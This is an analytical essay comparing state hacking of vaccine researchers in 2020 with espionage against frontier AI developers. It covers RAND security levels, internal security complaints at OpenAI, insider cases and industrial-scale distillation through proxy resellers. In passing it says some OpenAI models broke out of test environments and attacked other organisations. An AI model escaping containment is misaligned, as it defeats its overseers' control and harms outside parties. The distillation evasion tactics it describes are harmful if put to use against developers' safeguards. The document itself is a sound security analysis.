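The vaccine comparison is weaker for an AI developer's most valuable secret, its model weights. A hospital that ran part of a vaccine trial had data only on its own patients, and usually did not know which of them had received the vaccine. A cloud company that runs a model for its developer has the complete weights, so a thief could copy them there without breaking into the developer's own systems.

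## Were drug companies easier to break into than AI developers are?

A state that has narrowed its search to five AI developers still has to get into one of them, find what it wants and copy it. Some hackers got into vaccine researchers' systems in 2020, and a few probably completed all three steps. Whether AI developers would resist theft better depends on how well each industry's controls, staff vetting and habits protect it in practice, and on what the thief wants. Model weights are probably harder to steal than a vaccine maker's trial data, but training methods may well be easier.

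### Drug companies before the pandemic

The large drug companies of 2020 had spent decades guarding secrets from competitors who tried to copy their products, and hackers had reportedly targeted Bayer on China's behalf as recently as 2018. Drug companies also worked under rules that few software companies face. The FDA requires those that keep electronic records to limit who can use the system and to log changes. But such rules exist mainly to stop people from falsifying data, and a spy can read records without changing them.

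Their size and age also made these companies easier to break into. A firm that has bought rivals for decades inherits their computers. A factory may run old software for years to avoid having its process certified again.

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya entered the network of Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, through a server in its Ukrainian office. The server ran M.E.Doc, a tax program that many companies in Ukraine use, according to an expert cited in Appellate Law NJ's *A "Hostile/Warlike" Exclusion in an Insurance Policy Does Not Bar Coverage*. Hackers had planted the malware through a backdoor in that program. Merck said NotPetya infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. The infection reached 64 countries, and a consultant for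 Merck's insurers thought Russia had probably orchestrated the attack, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023).

The attack disrupted manufacturing, research and sales around the world. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, reports about $260 million in lost sales that year and $285 million in other costs after insurance payments. Merck expected to lose about $200 million more in sales in 2018, for a total of about $745 million. The shutdown also left Merck short of Gardasil 9, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, when demand was unexpectedly high. It had to borrow doses from a US government stockpile, which reduced sales in the third quarter alone by about $240 million (Merck, 2017). Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

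NotPetya's makers designed it to spread fast and lock up data, not to quietly find and copy one file, so Merck's losses don't measure how easily a spy could have stolen from the company. But malware that can spread from a tax server in Ukraine to 40,000 machines has met few internal barriers, and a spy in the same network would have met few either. NotPetya got in through a supplier's software, as did the Lazarus group when it broke into a vaccine maker in September 2020. A company can do everything right on its own computers and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

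Merck told investors that it was improving its defences across the company. Its rivals had three years to learn from what happened to Merck. The big drug makers were therefore probably better protected in 2020 than Merck was in 2017, though no public figures show by how much.

Many organizations with vaccine research were very different from Merck. Moderna had about 830 employees at the end of 2019 and had never brought a drug to market. Small biotechnology companies like it tend to spend their money on research and may have only a few people working on security. Universities, one of which was the alleged victim in the Xu case, have larger networks but much less control over them, because students and visiting researchers come and go, bring their own computers and expect to share their work.

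### What the rush of 2020 changed

In the spring of 2020, many office staff at these organisations began working from home, although laboratory and factory workers mostly could not. Companies had to allow remote access to systems that staff had previously used only inside the building. Some of the published software flaws that APT29 exploited that year were in remote-access products. An overworked technical team might once have left such a flaw for a quiet month, but now a foreign intelligence service could use it to reach the company's files.

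Vaccine development also spread secrets more widely and quickly. Developers signed up manufacturers and trial sites within months, and each new partner needed documents and passwords. The EMA began reviewing vaccine data before the trials had finished, so companies sent it batches of material that was still secret.

Some changes helped the defenders. Governments publicly warned that spies were targeting vaccine research, and British and American security agencies gave some developers direct help that an ordinary drug company wouldn't have had. It is hard to say whether the warnings and help outweighed the haste, because the NCSC's count of coronavirus incidents doesn't show how many attempts the defenders stopped. There also seems to be no public measure of how well vaccine developers as a group protected themselves.

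### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

There is at least a scale for AI developers' security. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including senior security staff from frontier AI developers. The report divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each.

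| Attacker class | What the attacker can put into one operation | Typical example | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Major criminal group, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
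| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Many state hacking groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

"Stop" overstates the protection at every level. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart "most" standard operations by leading state groups (OC4), and RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority ones. The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

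The lower levels are largely ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and, at SL2, keeping the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds protection against insiders, which SL2 leaves out even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 a developer has to limit who can use the weights and let those people work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when customers are using the model. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

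The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Several insisted that a few dozen employees at most should have access to the weights, but others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are therefore informed judgements about which defences stop which attackers, and nobody has publicly tested the upper ones against a real OC5 operation.

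On this scale, the fake login pages, guessed passwords and published software flaws used in the vaccine episode are within reach of an OC2 attacker, and often of an OC1 attacker. A drug company breached by one of these methods probably had gaps at the SL1 or SL2 level. But a state hacking group that can get in with a simple method has no reason to use a more advanced one, so the record of 2020 doesn't show what the same group could have done against a stronger target.

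### How close do AI developers come?

In 2024, RAND reported, without rating individual companies, that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. It called SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible", at least partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

Two years later the same organisation extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote that most frontier AI developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The uncertainty is surprising at this stage of AI development, since those levels are only meant to keep out hobbyists and lone professionals. It probably reflects how little developers reveal about their security.

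People are still planning how to reach the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 document whose first revision sets out requirements for AI data centres, starts from RAND's definition of that level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach it in the United States. Nevo is an author of both RAND studies, so he has an interest in the scale, but such a programme would have little point if developers had already reached that level.

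The developers mostly claim less than SL4. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said the standard should protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular with new methods or recruited insiders. That is much closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4. Google's safety framework of the same year used RAND's scale directly and recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Recommending these levels does not amount to claiming that Google had reached them. OpenAI's statements in the autumn of 2026 describe measures such as restricted storage for sensitive code and regular reviews of internal tools, but don't name a level.

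OpenAI and Anthropic also advertise the certificates that business customers usually ask for, such as ISO 27001. These show that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but not that it could keep out a state hacking group, and many certified companies have lost data.

None of this is an independent test. If the published claims are accurate, the leading developers can resist criminals fairly well, but they make no firm promise that they can resist the states that hacked vaccine researchers.

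### The warnings from inside OpenAI

The most detailed public account of conditions inside an AI developer is a November 2026 Reuters report on OpenAI, carried by The Indian Express. According to the report, staff had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to top managers and the board. Some employees came away convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

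Their main complaint concerned access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, and anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The code's complexity may once have deterred thieves who had to read it themselves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three of the people added that researchers often modified the isolated environments in which they test new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security holes.

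In 2023 an OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, titled an internal memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" because he feared China could infiltrate the company and study its work. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels. By that account the breach was limited, but staff were discussing such details where every colleague could read them.

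DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story from September 2026, describes more recent warnings, including emails in which two employees told executives that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible. Independent researchers also said they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code. They said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

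The two employees were worried mainly about what a model might do from inside a test, and some of OpenAI's models did later break out and attack other organisations. Containing a model is a separate task from keeping thieves out, but the two overlap where they depend on the same internal tools. A company that skips checks on one to save time may well skip them on the other.

OpenAI disputes this account. It told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls, the shared store does not contain all its code or any model weights, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It told the Times it had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers reported, though a spokesman conceded "a need to move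 faster".

Neither newspaper named the employees, and people who complain about a former employer are not a random sample of its staff. But their specific claims can be checked, and OpenAI's reply does not rebut several of them. It denied that the weights were in the shared store but did not deny that the store was widely readable. An outside test in July 2026 also supports the complaint. Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival model from Anthropic to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there they reached the shared store.

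If the account is right, OpenAI protected its training methods less well than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic secrets, and at the second, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. A company where any programmer can read about unrelated projects doesn't meet that level, however well it guards its model files. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. On this account, OpenAI would for a time have missed even the level 2 target.

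In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), in early November OpenAI more than quadrupled its rewards for people who report critical flaws and announced that it would work with the start-up Cathedral Systems to test its defences. A few days earlier, Cathedral said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

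There is no comparable account from inside the other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told the Times that its security was very bad and that its competitors were not much better. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Vaccine makers were also racing in 2020, but the pressure eased once their vaccines were on the market, whereas AI developers have been hurrying since 2022.

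### A file of terabytes and a secret in one message

The files that the two industries have to protect also differ greatly in size. The FDA's briefing on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine ran to 53 pages, and even a full trial report with its appendices is a small file by modern standards. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, according to RAND. If a trial report takes up 20 megabytes and a set of weights one terabyte, the weights are 50,000 times as large.

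Stealing model weights requires an unusually large transfer, which is easier to notice and block than a small one. Most staff and customers need only the model's answers, so a developer can also keep the weights in a few guarded places and let nobody copy them. A drug company, by contrast, has to let regulators read its trial reports. The developer's advantage shrinks with each copy of the weights that a cloud company holds.

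Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some training methods, by contrast, would fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and that a spy could learn others from a glimpse of a screen. They give the attention mechanism, which nearly all of today's language models depend on, as an example of an important idea that could have leaked through an overheard phone call. But a complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief who has only the central idea still has to build the rest.

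| Secret | How much there is to copy | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trial report | A small file | The company, its contractors, regulators |
| Vaccine manufacturing know-how | Many documents, and some of it unwritten | Factories, contract manufacturers, staff |
| Model weights | Up to terabytes | The developer's servers, cloud companies |
| Training method | Anything from one message to a large body of code | Code, documents, chats, staff |

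Drug companies had compact secrets too. The mRNA sequence of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine is only about 4,300 letters long. The vaccine industry's nearest equivalent to an AI developer's training methods is manufacturing know-how, which consists of the knowledge and habits of many people. Model weights have no good equivalent in the vaccine case, because no single file would have let a government produce a vaccine the next day.

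Staff pose a greater risk when the secret is small enough to remember. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human spying, including careless talk at conferences and parties, as the greatest threat to training methods. Insider cases at AI developers, such as that of the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room, fit that concern. Protecting methods properly also burdens staff in a way that protecting a file does not. At the top level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel and even living quarters on site. Few researchers who could work elsewhere would accept that, and AI developers compete hard for them.

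### Why the success rate doesn't carry over

If an analyst knew how often attacks on vaccine researchers succeeded in 2020, applying that rate to AI developers would still be a mistake, even if both industries were equally easy to break into. After getting in, a thief still has to reach the secret and copy it out unnoticed. The invented figures below assume a 50% chance of getting in in each case.

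| Secret | Get in | Reach it | Copy it out unnoticed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trial report | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| Model weights | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Training method | 50% | 70% | 95% | 33% |

An analyst who applied the vaccine figure of 27% to AI developers would overestimate the danger to the weights ninefold and slightly underestimate the danger to the methods. The estimate for the weights depends heavily on the developer's competence. If poor security practices raised the chance of reaching the weights to 60% and of copying them out to 70%, a theft would succeed 21% of the time, not far below the vaccine figure.

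Two further changes since 2020 make the old rates look too low for any target. Hackers now have AI tools. RAND classifies operations by the people, weeks and dollars they use, and the Hacktron break-in suggests that three people can now do more in a week than when RAND drew up the scale. A state may also try harder. Much of the vaccine hacking used cheap methods against many organisations, but a government that badly wanted one company's model could pay for an OC4 or OC5 operation.

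However, the leading AI developers have advantages that a typical vaccine laboratory lacked. They have a great deal of money, employ some of the best programmers in the world and can use their own models to look for flaws. They also have fewer old factories and inherited networks to defend. These advantages help most where developers choose to use them, and on the available evidence their first priority is protecting model weights.

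The vaccine case therefore probably makes stealing weights look easier than it is, and stealing training methods look harder than it is. The second judgement is less certain because it relies heavily on one company and on people who were unhappy with it.

No public audit seems to measure the security of drug companies and AI developers in the same way. RAND wrote its security levels for AI and did not apply them to anyone else. Broader standards, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suit both industries, but they increasingly leave each organisation to set its own requirements. RAND warns that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires, so a vaccine maker and an AI developer could both follow the framework faithfully and have very different protection.

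A fair comparison would need one team of testers to attack both kinds of company with the same budget and a specific secret to steal. Companies hire such teams but rarely publish the results, and RAND asks for elite outside teams from SL3 upwards. Nobody can now test how secure vaccine makers were in 2020, because six years of updates have replaced the networks the hackers encountered.

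## What attacks on AI developers have come to light, and do they fit the vaccine pattern?

By December 2026, the public record of attempts to obtain secrets from AI developers went back more than four years, while the well-documented wave of vaccine hacking lasted about 13 months. The table lists the main AI cases but omits the October 2026 breaches at AI suppliers, which nobody has linked to a state. It also omits hackers who only use AI, because using a chatbot to write malware is not an attack on the chatbot's developer. Much of what security companies publish about states and AI concerns such users. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

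| When | Target | Who | Method | What they took | Evidence of a link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Copied files while employed | More than 500 files, many on AI data centres | Conviction for economic espionage, but no sign of orders from a government |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown | Broke into an internal forum | Details of its technology | None |
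| From late 2023 | US research institution | UNC6508, tied to China | Broke in through research software | Passwords and emails | One company's assessment |
| 2024 | OpenAI staff | SweetSpecter, thought to be Chinese | Malware sent by email | Nothing, by OpenAI's account | One company's suspicion |
| Late 2024 to mid-2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Six Chinese companies | Distillation | Billions of tokens of output | Official, but only that the government was "likely" aware |
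| Charged in early 2026 | Google and other technology companies | Three engineers with ties to Iran | Copied secrets while employed | Trade secrets, some about processors | No charge of acting for Iran |
| March 2026 | Users of a software library, including OpenAI | UNC1069, tied to North Korea | Malware in shared code | Nothing from OpenAI, by its account | Two companies' assessments |
| June 2026 | Users of Mastra, an AI toolkit | Sapphire Sleet, tied to North Korea | Malware in shared code | Not public | One company's assessment |
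| September 2026 | OpenAI | Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, by prosecutors' account | Hidden recorder | Recordings of meetings | No charge of acting for a state |

### Break-ins and poisoned software

In early 2023, an outsider took details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the breach became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The executives did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed that the intruder had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the intruder, but they reached that view without help from the FBI, which was best placed to check it. The breach is good evidence that an outsider could get in, but it doesn't show what any state wants.

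Suspected Chinese hackers targeted OpenAI the following year. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The attachment contained malware that would have let the hackers take over the reader's computer. OpenAI said its filters stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts. The security company Proofpoint had described a matching campaign that May, aimed at fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have ties to one leading American AI organisation. The short list suggests the hackers wanted something from that organisation in particular. This is the clearest public case of a suspected state hacking group targeting a frontier AI developer.

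North Korean hackers reached OpenAI much less directly in 2026, through Axios, a free software library that many programs use to fetch data from the web. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March the hackers took over the account of the volunteer who maintains it and published two versions that installed malware. Administrators removed them about three hours after the attack began, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Hijack Axios npm Package to Spread RATs*. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

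One of the computers that downloaded the infected code belonged to OpenAI, which used it to sign its Mac apps. Macs use the signature to check which company an app comes from, so a thief with OpenAI's signing certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the malware had not copied the certificate, but revoked it anyway. The company found no evidence that the hackers had stolen user data or intellectual property, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports.

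The hackers poisoned code that almost any company might download, so they probably weren't targeting OpenAI specifically when it became one of the companies that did. They also kept using the method. Microsoft blamed a North Korean group, Sapphire Sleet, for a similar attack in June on Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI applications (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). In July, Amazon's cloud division linked the Axios attack to others on the same public store of code (Muncaster, 2026, *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*). Mastra's users include people who work with AI, but Mastra doesn't train frontier models, so it has no frontier weights to steal.

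The UNC6508 case looks more like the vaccine hacking. Google's analysts, who tie this hacking group to China, reported in early 2026 that it had broken into an American research institution in late 2023 through REDCap, a program that hospitals and universities use to store research data. The group later set up a rule that secretly forwarded any email containing one of about 150 search terms, which resembles the alleged theft from virologists' mailboxes in the Xu case. But the topics Google listed were mainly defence, foreign policy and medical research, so the case is stronger evidence that Chinese hackers still steal from research institutions than that they want AI secrets.

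### Employees who took secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. The US Department of Justice charged him in 2024, alleging that he had stolen more than 500 confidential files while covertly working for two companies in China. The files described parts of the data centres in which Google trained its AI models. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding pasted the material into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Prosecutors say he did this for about a year. When he was away, a colleague scanned his badge so that he seemed to be in the office. One of the two companies was his own, and a document promoting it said of Google's system, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it".

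In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would help a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for it. Ding seems to have started on his own, to get rich. His case is the only one in the table in which a court has decided whom the theft would benefit, but it does not show that a Chinese spy agency was operating inside Google.

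The evidence about Iran is thinner. In early 2026 prosecutors charged Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that they moved confidential data to Iran, among other places. The secrets that prosecutors have described concern processors and their security rather than AI models. The charges also include obstructing justice, but not acting for Iran's government or intending to help it, and moving data to Iran doesn't prove that the government wanted it.

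The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan has drawn more attention than either. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

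Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to learn how to build a speech-activated recorder and encrypt its recordings. His phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He had also spent about a month asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

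Alfozan's links to the Saudi elite are unusual for a software engineer. A member of the royal family repeatedly urged him on WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan agreed, but said he would wait until he owned his OpenAI shares outright. When agents arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for three days later. Prosecutors say in a filing reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* that his wife and baby left the day after the arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. They also say he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

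None of this shows that he spied for Saudi Arabia. He is charged only with intercepting conversations and has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (The Times of Israel) and *‘No spy story’* (Hindustan Times) both took their account of the hearing from The New York Times, so they are not independent sources.

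At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for his job, which could explain why prosecutors have not called it theft. They have since asked the judge to put him back in custody because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). But the messages published so far are about recruiting him, and a government that wants an engineer's knowledge can legally offer him a job.

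Employees also take secrets to ordinary competitors. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI accused a former engineer of copying its files before a planned move to OpenAI. The case did not involve a foreign government. AI developers would face insider theft even if no foreign government were interested in them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, has claimed that Chinese spies are working inside the leading AI companies. He was in a position to hear about spying, at least at Anthropic, but this is one former employee's claim, and no prosecutor or company has publicly confirmed it. The nearest known case is Ding, who worked at Google, acted mainly for his own benefit, and had left by the end of 2023. Like the unsourced reports about Spanish vaccine laboratories, Coxon's claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it yet.

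### Copying through ordinary accounts

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

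American developers block users in China, so the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared each one among several programmers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The software also checked the quality of the answers, in case the developer had started sending bad ones on purpose. MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick the tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

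The agencies' advisory is the closest AI equivalent of the joint warning about APT29 in July 2020. It names culprits and lists signs that potential victims can look for, such as a cheap subscription that carries a whole company's traffic. But it links the activity to a state far less firmly. In 2020 the agencies assessed that APT29 was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence, while in 2026 they wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what the companies were doing. In American intelligence reports "likely" normally means a probability of about 55% to 80%, and a government can be aware of something without having ordered it.

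Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The mistake does not undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made from their own records, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which.

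A congressional report of November 2026 adds less support than it seems to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months jointly investigating Chinese models in American businesses, but the report's foreword relies on the findings of earlier federal investigations for the use of proxies and fraudulent accounts.

The most precise numbers come from the developers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Only Anthropic can see the logs behind that count, and it has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its Chinese competitors. Even an accurate count can mislead, because it measures questions asked. By Anthropic's figures DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, yet the three agencies put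 DeepSeek first. Nobody can convert the exchanges into a number of attacks comparable with the vaccine record.

Whether distillation belongs in such a comparison is also debatable. The six companies broke the developers' terms of use, but they obtained the kind of answers that the developers sell. The closest vaccine counterpart is the Stanford researchers' reverse engineering of the mRNA sequences, which nobody called hacking. If an analyst counts distillation as an attack on AI developers but leaves reverse engineering out of the vaccine record, that choice will partly explain why AI developers appear to face more attacks.

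### Which countries appear

China accounts for the most cases in the table, with four of the nine, including the only conviction and by far the largest extraction of material. North Korea accounts for two. But only one of the four Chinese cases, the 2024 emails, involves suspected state hackers targeting a frontier AI developer. The other three involved an engineer with a start-up, private companies, and hackers whose known victim was a research institution.

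Russia does not appear among the known attackers of AI developers. The hacker whom Anthropic matched with the Russian group APT29 was using Claude, not trying to steal it. The closest case is the November 2026 indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen accused of travelling covertly to the United States to watch the employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) says Russia targeted the company because it had helped Ukraine. Prosecutors did not describe the company as an AI developer, and the charges are about surveillance and stalking. If the charges are true, Russia was willing to send someone to California because of the war, which fits the view that its interest in technology follows its army's needs.

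The only link to Iran in the known cases is the three engineers. The only link to Saudi Arabia, which had no part in the known vaccine hacking, is Alfozan, and prosecutors have not accused the Saudi government of anything. A list of suspects based on the events of 2020 would therefore have been right to include China and partly right about North Korea. Public evidence does not yet support including Russia and Iran.

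### The seven predictions against the record

"States will target AI developers" combines seven predictions. The vaccine case strongly supported only one of them, that Russia, China and North Korea would be willing to do so. The AI record supports that prediction for China. North Korea's hackers have been willing to infect AI companies, but they would probably have infected any company that used the same code. No public case shows whether Russia is willing.

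The known attacks on AI developers reveal little about the attackers' technical ability, because a group capable of more would take care not to leave evidence of it. A filter blocked the 2024 emails. In March 2026, malware from North Korean hackers ran on a sensitive OpenAI computer, so the country's hackers can get that far, at least by luck.

The intensity of state attacks on AI developers is hard to judge because the available counts measure requests and downloads, not the number of operations a state has run against a developer. Duration is clearer. The agencies say the distillation began in late 2024, and Z.AI was still doing it in mid-2026. That campaign alone has lasted longer than the well-documented vaccine hacking and shows no sign of ending, so anyone who predicted a short burst from the vaccine record would have been wrong.

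The vaccine case was a better guide to the choice of target. Of the five hacking cases in the AI table, two targeted OpenAI, two targeted shared software and one targeted a research institution. An analyst who had learned from 2020 to watch suppliers and research institutions would have been watching the right kinds of targets.

The two records differ most in method. Nearly all the known vaccine cases involved remote hacking. Hackers have attacked AI developers too, but among those cases only the 2023 intruder is known to have got anything from a frontier developer. The material known to have left AI developers went mostly by other routes. Ding copied files he could open at work, the six Chinese companies asked questions through accounts, and Alfozan, if the allegations are true, walked into a meeting room. A security team that had prepared for a repeat of the 2020 vaccine hacks would have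 trained its staff to spot suspicious emails and might have missed all three.

Insiders may be overrepresented in court records, though, because the FBI can arrest an engineer in California, while a hacker in Pyongyang or Shanghai will probably never stand trial. Developers can also detect distillation easily, because every query arrives on their own servers.

No developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks of weights involved people who had legitimate access to them. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Thieves have had more success with methods and designs, as in the Ding case. This fits the earlier judgement that weights are harder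 to steal than training methods, but there are only a handful of cases, and the next one could change that judgement.

### Why so little is public

Governments had good reasons to publicise the vaccine hacking. A public advisory was the quickest way to reach all the projects, many of which belonged to universities and small companies that had no regular contact with an intelligence service. Governments could also embarrass Russia, with little downside for themselves, by accusing it of stealing from vaccine researchers during a pandemic.

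Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, a government can warn them privately and has less need to publish a warning, which may also reveal how it found the hackers. The public therefore probably learns about a smaller share of the attempts than it did in 2020, even if officials know just as much. The congressional report on Chinese models has a classified annex, so officials know some things about the subject that they have not published.

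The companies have their own reasons to keep a theft quiet, since news of it alarms customers and investors and can help the next thief. The law does not always require them to disclose it. American companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors, but they decide themselves whether an attack meets that test. Most data breach laws protect personal information, which does not include model weights. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, and it exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

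OpenAI itself announced the emails of 2024, the infected software library and the hidden recorder. In each case, it could say that it had stopped the attack or had seen no sign of a serious loss. In a fourth case, an intruder did get technical details, and the public learned of the breach from the press more than a year later. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit what one would expect if companies are more willing to disclose attacks that did little harm.

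Sometimes a company doesn't know it has been targeted. Ding had been uploading files for about a year when Google found out in December 2023. OpenAI found Alfozan's alleged recorder in two days, but that was an object in a meeting room, and someone who photographs a screen at home leaves much less to find.

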